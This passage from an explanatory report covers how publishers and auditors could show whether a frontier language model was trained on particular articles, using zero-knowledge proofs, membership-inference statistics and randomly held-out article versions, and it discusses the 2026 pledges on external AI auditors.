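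An auditor could query the training data without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZKAudit, a system in which auditors can request further calculations after the developer has proved that it trained the model as claimed. For example, an auditor could request a search of the data for a particular article, with a proof that the result is correct.

The obstacle is computing time, because the proof has to cover every calculation in every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the published systems. Among the earlier ones, Kaizen proved training steps for the largest model, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, and needed 882 seconds per step. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take 184 days, without accounting for GPT-2 being twelve times as large. Liu and Sharma report that another system, zkDL,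 needs less than a second per step for 10 million parameters. They still consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical, though they also cite a June 2026 paper titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Fine-tuning is more realistic to prove, especially with LoRA, which trains very few weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving per step in its less demanding setting, or nearly two days for 10,000 steps. Anyone can check the final proof on a laptop in about a fifth of a second. Such a proof could show what data a company used to fine-tune an open model, but not what data the original model was trained on.

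Liang and colleagues reach 13 billion parameters by proving something much simpler, the loss of a finished model on a given text. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. They estimate that this takes 131 seconds for a 512-token text, by adding up separate timings for the main operations. At that speed, 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, but it could give an outsider trustworthy losses for a membership test or dataset inference without access to the weights.

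The auditor would still need comparable documents that the developer hadn't used. The method also rounds the model's numbers, which could matter when the signal is so faint. Liang and colleagues argue that the rounding is harmless for differences in loss of about 0.3 per token. In the OLMo experiment, however, including an arXiv paper in the training data changed the paper's log-probability by only about 0.023 per token.

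## Planning an audit of a frontier model

Suppose a publisher believes that a frontier developer trained its latest chatbot on the publisher's archive of 10,000 articles. The newest 2,000 carry random marks. For each of these, editors approved two versions that differ only in wording after the opening sentence, and a coin toss decided which one went online. The publisher kept the other version private and left a sealed record of the tosses with a notary. What the publisher can prove depends on its access to the model and on decisions it has to make before running any test.

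### Writing the plan

The claim "the developer used our journalism" is too vague to test. To make it testable, the publisher has to specify which model version, articles and training stages it covers, and whether paraphrases or quotations on other websites count. For example, the publisher might claim that the developer trained this version, at some stage, on the published wording of at least some of the marked articles. The null hypothesis would be that the training data did not include the published wording of any marked article, from any source.

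Before anyone queries the model, the plan should then record what access the publisher has, which score the publisher will compute, the prompts, the articles to leave out and the threshold for an accusation. Niu and colleagues' guarantee on error rates holds only if the auditor chooses the scoring rule before using the calibration documents, which are known non-members used to compute the p-values. The number of these documents also limits the threshold. With 99 of them, p-values come in steps of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.025 has the same effect as one of 0.02. A threshold of 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 calibration documents.

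The publisher should next run the whole procedure on models known not to have been trained on the articles, such as those released before the articles appeared. If the procedure flags one of these models, something may be wrong with the test. For instance, the prompts may reveal the published wording. But flagging none of them does not establish a low false positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the publisher would need to test about 300 independent models of this kind without a single false positive. There are not that many to test, so the 1% bound has to come from the coin tosses.

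The plan should also include an estimate of the test's power, which is its true positive rate for the kind of use alleged. Auditors can get one by adding similar marked articles to the training data of an open model and measuring how often the test detects them. The estimate will be rough, because the open model is smaller and was trained differently, but without it nobody can interpret a negative result.

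### Twenty tests and one alarm

A publisher that tries four methods on five models has run 20 tests. If every developer is innocent, each test has a false positive rate of 1% and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 0.18,$$

or 18%. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Twenty tests at 0.0005 have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm between them, even if their results are related.

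An auditor who only wants to know where to look next can be less strict. Niu and colleagues choose suspicious documents with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which works just as well for a list of collections. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from the lowest upwards and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of wrong names the auditor will tolerate on average. For 20 collections and $q = 10\%$, the limits start at 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. If the four lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1, the auditor lists three collections. That is a reasonable basis for requesting records from a developer. It is a poor basis for a lawsuit over any one of the three.

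Power matters most when the result is negative. Take a test with 20% power and a 1% false positive rate, and a judge who starts at even odds. After a positive result, the probability that the developer used the articles is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 95\%.$$

After a negative result, it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.99} = 45\%.$$

The negative result has barely changed the judge's estimate of the probability, though the developer's lawyers may well present it as vindication. A negative result from a test with 80% power would have lowered that estimate to 17%. An audit report that gives only the result and the false positive rate omits the test's power, which the judge needs to tell these two cases apart.

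### What the publisher could claim

The coin tosses allow the same test at every level of access. The tester scores both versions of each marked article and counts the articles for which the model favors the published one. If the published wording had no influence on training, the model cannot reflect the tosses, and the count behaves like the number of heads in 2,000 fair coin tosses, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 22. For a false positive rate of 1%, the publisher needs a count of at least 1,053. This is in effect the ranking test of Zhang and colleagues with two alternatives per article.

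The power depends on how far training tilts the model towards the published versions:

| Share of articles for which the model favors the published version | Chance of reaching 1,053 |
|---|---|
| 51% | 7% |
| 52% | 29% |
| 53% | 63% |
| 54% | 89% |
| 55% | 98% |

**With generated text only**, the tester can give the model an article's opening sentence, which is the same in both versions, and note which version the continuation resembles more. The false positive rate is still 1%, but the tilt is probably tiny. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that ordinary replies from a model only mildly exposed to a watermark do not give p-values low enough for reliable detection. At a tilt of 51%, the publisher would need about 25,000 marked articles for 80% power, but it has only 2,000.

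The publisher could also try to extract passages from all 10,000 articles, including the 8,000 without marks. This is unlikely to work for text that the model saw only once. In one of Hayes and colleagues' models, even the easiest to extract of the members that LiRA identified most confidently would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Articles that many websites copied are easier to extract, but the developer can say that it got them from one of those sites. With text alone, the publisher will most likely be unable to claim anything, or will be able to show only that the model memorized a few famous passages.

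**With log-probabilities**, the tester can directly compare the model's loss on the two versions. Rastogi and colleagues' benchmark results, where 600 questions gave a p-value of about 0.001, correspond to the model favouring the published version of roughly 54% of articles when the publisher keeps one private version of each. The expected count would be 1,080 of 2,000 articles, with a p-value of about 0.0002. The publisher could then tell a court that the developer very probably trained on its published wording, and a statistician for the other side would have little basis for disputing the false positive rate.

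That estimate of the tilt may be too optimistic. At 1,000 tokens each, the marked articles total 2 million tokens, or 0.00002% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Rastogi and colleagues' benchmarks were also a tiny share of the training data, but probably a larger one. A frontier model is far larger than theirs and may retain more from a single training pass, but no published experiment shows whether this offsets the marked articles' smaller share of the data.

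Like the p-value of any pooled test, the count would not show how many of the articles the developer used. It would also not cover the 8,000 older articles, for which the publisher has neither random alternatives nor a well-matched held-out set. A court may reasonably infer, from how companies gather web pages, that a company that collected the newest articles also collected the older ones, but the developer could rebut this with evidence that it started collecting late.

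**With an inspector inside the company**, the publisher can ask about all 10,000 articles. The inspector searches the training data for exact and near copies and reports how many of the articles it contained, where they came from, how often the developer repeated them and at which stages of training. She might find, for example, that 6,300 articles came from Common Crawl and that a quality filter removed 900 of them before training, which no test of the model could show.

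The inspector can also check her search of the records and the coin test against each other. If she finds none of the 2,000 marked articles but the model favors the published version of 1,080 of them, the records are probably incomplete. If she finds all 2,000 but the model favors the published version of only 1,010, the test lacked the power to detect that they were used in training. She still has to establish that the records belong to the released model.

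### Why frontier models are harder to audit

Developers of frontier models mostly hide log-probabilities, but they could give them to an auditor for an agreed set of texts without making them available to everyone. Without log-probabilities, an auditor who queried the model once for every token of the 2,000 marked articles would make about two million queries.

The auditor also has to make sure the model stays the same throughout the audit. Companies update products under the same name, so the plan should record the exact model version, and the tester should score both versions of an article on the same day. Copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage would also show when a signal appeared.

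Rewritten data limits the coin test more severely, because the test depends on exact wording. The content may also have arrived in training examples that another company's model wrote, in which case even the developer's own files might contain no recognizable copy of it.

An auditor with reference models would not need marks, and might manage with fewer than the 128 models that Hayes and colleagues used. Increasing the number of reference models from one to eight improved LiRA's AUC by 13.3%, and increasing it from eight to 64 added only another 7.6%. But even one extra training run of a frontier model costs far more than a publisher or a court could pay, and the model's developer would have to supply the data.

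### Coin tosses before training

A developer can easily create good comparison documents if it acts before training. A neutral party could pick 20,000 of the news articles the developer has collected, put near copies into groups and, for each group, actually carry out the coin toss that Zhang and colleagues imagined. The developer then removes every group that came up tails from the training data, so the articles that stayed in and those that came out differ only by chance.

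The same party could also plant new documents about invented events, like those in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments. If the developer trained on some of them once, some four times and some sixteen times, and left others out, an auditor could measure how strong a trace each level of exposure leaves in that particular model. The neutral party would have to keep the list of held-out and planted texts secret during training, or the developer could treat them differently from the rest. (A secret list is hard to combine with removing the held-out articles, so the neutral party would have to run that step itself.)

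These documents are mainly useful for measuring a test's statistical power. If a pooled test easily separates 10,000 included news articles from 10,000 excluded ones, a negative result on the publisher's archive deserves some weight. If the test can't separate them, the developer can't cite a negative result in its defense. The documents wouldn't settle the publisher's case by themselves. If the developer denies ever collecting the archive, there are no held-out articles from it, and articles from other newspapers may differ from the publisher's in style or in how well known they are.

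### Showing that something was left out

A developer may want to prove that it left certain data out of training, such as a benchmark (so that people can trust the model's score), patients' private records, or texts that explain how to make dangerous pathogens. The usual tests take absence as the null hypothesis, and failing to reject a hypothesis does not establish it. If a judge starts at even odds that the developer used the data, a negative result from a test with a 1% false positive rate would lower that belief to 5% only if the test had about 95% power. The test would need that power even if the data was paraphrased, translated or appeared only once, and no existing test of a model's outputs comes close. Running several tests adds less evidence than it would if they failed independently, because they can all miss a reworded text for the same reason.

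A benchmark is the easiest of these cases, since the auditor has a list of questions to look for. The auditor may have no right to see private records, let alone send them to the model. No complete list of hazardous biology texts exists. An evaluator can ask the model dangerous questions, but a refusal may come from safety training, and a correct answer may come from ordinary textbooks. Such questions measure what the model is able and willing to do, which may well matter more for safety than where it learned to do it, but they don't show what the developer left out of the training data.

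Tests on outputs can still refute a claim that a model was not trained on particular data. If the model reproduces a benchmark's unpublished answers, a claim that it was not trained on them is almost certainly false, whatever the records show.

To support a claim that it kept certain data out of training, the developer needs complete training records, fixed before training and tied to the finished model. An inspector can search the training records for exact copies, near copies and translations of a benchmark or a set of private records. She should also check any training data generated by other models, and the inputs those models were given. For hazardous biology, somebody first has to write down what counts as hazardous, and the developer has to run a filter based on that definition over the whole dataset. If the raw data contained 50,000 hazardous documents and the filter caught 98% of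 them, the model would still have trained on 1,000.

Reading a sample will not find all the hazardous documents that remain. An auditor who reads 3,000 random documents and finds nothing hazardous can be 95% confident that the hazardous share is below about 0.1%. In a dataset of ten billion documents, that could still be up to about ten million. The auditor would learn more by adding known hazardous texts, including paraphrased ones, to the data before filtering and counting how many get through. The developer must then remove those texts before training. The auditor could then report that this method found no matching text in these records, and how often the method misses such text. The evidence would not support a claim that the data contained none.

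### What the auditors of 2026 will examine

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 4 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

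The promise carries out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee oversees the process. Training data does not appear in that description. An auditor could plausibly examine it if a company counted the filtering of hazardous biology texts among its controls, but nothing in the four layers would give the auditor a reason to check the training data for a newspaper's archive.

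The depth of these audits is also uncertain. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Government testing has a similar focus. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provide for evaluations before and after release, mainly to assess capabilities and improve security. The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing models up to 30 days before release. According to Fortune (2026), the administration has declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it covers training data. The EU's AI Office won't look for particular works in training data either.

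The publisher would therefore need a court order or the developer's agreement to send in an inspector. The companies could widen their auditors' assignments to include searching the training data and holding out documents at random. The searches could begin with existing models, if the records survive. Holding out documents would have to wait for the next training run, because the random selection must happen before a model is trained on the articles.
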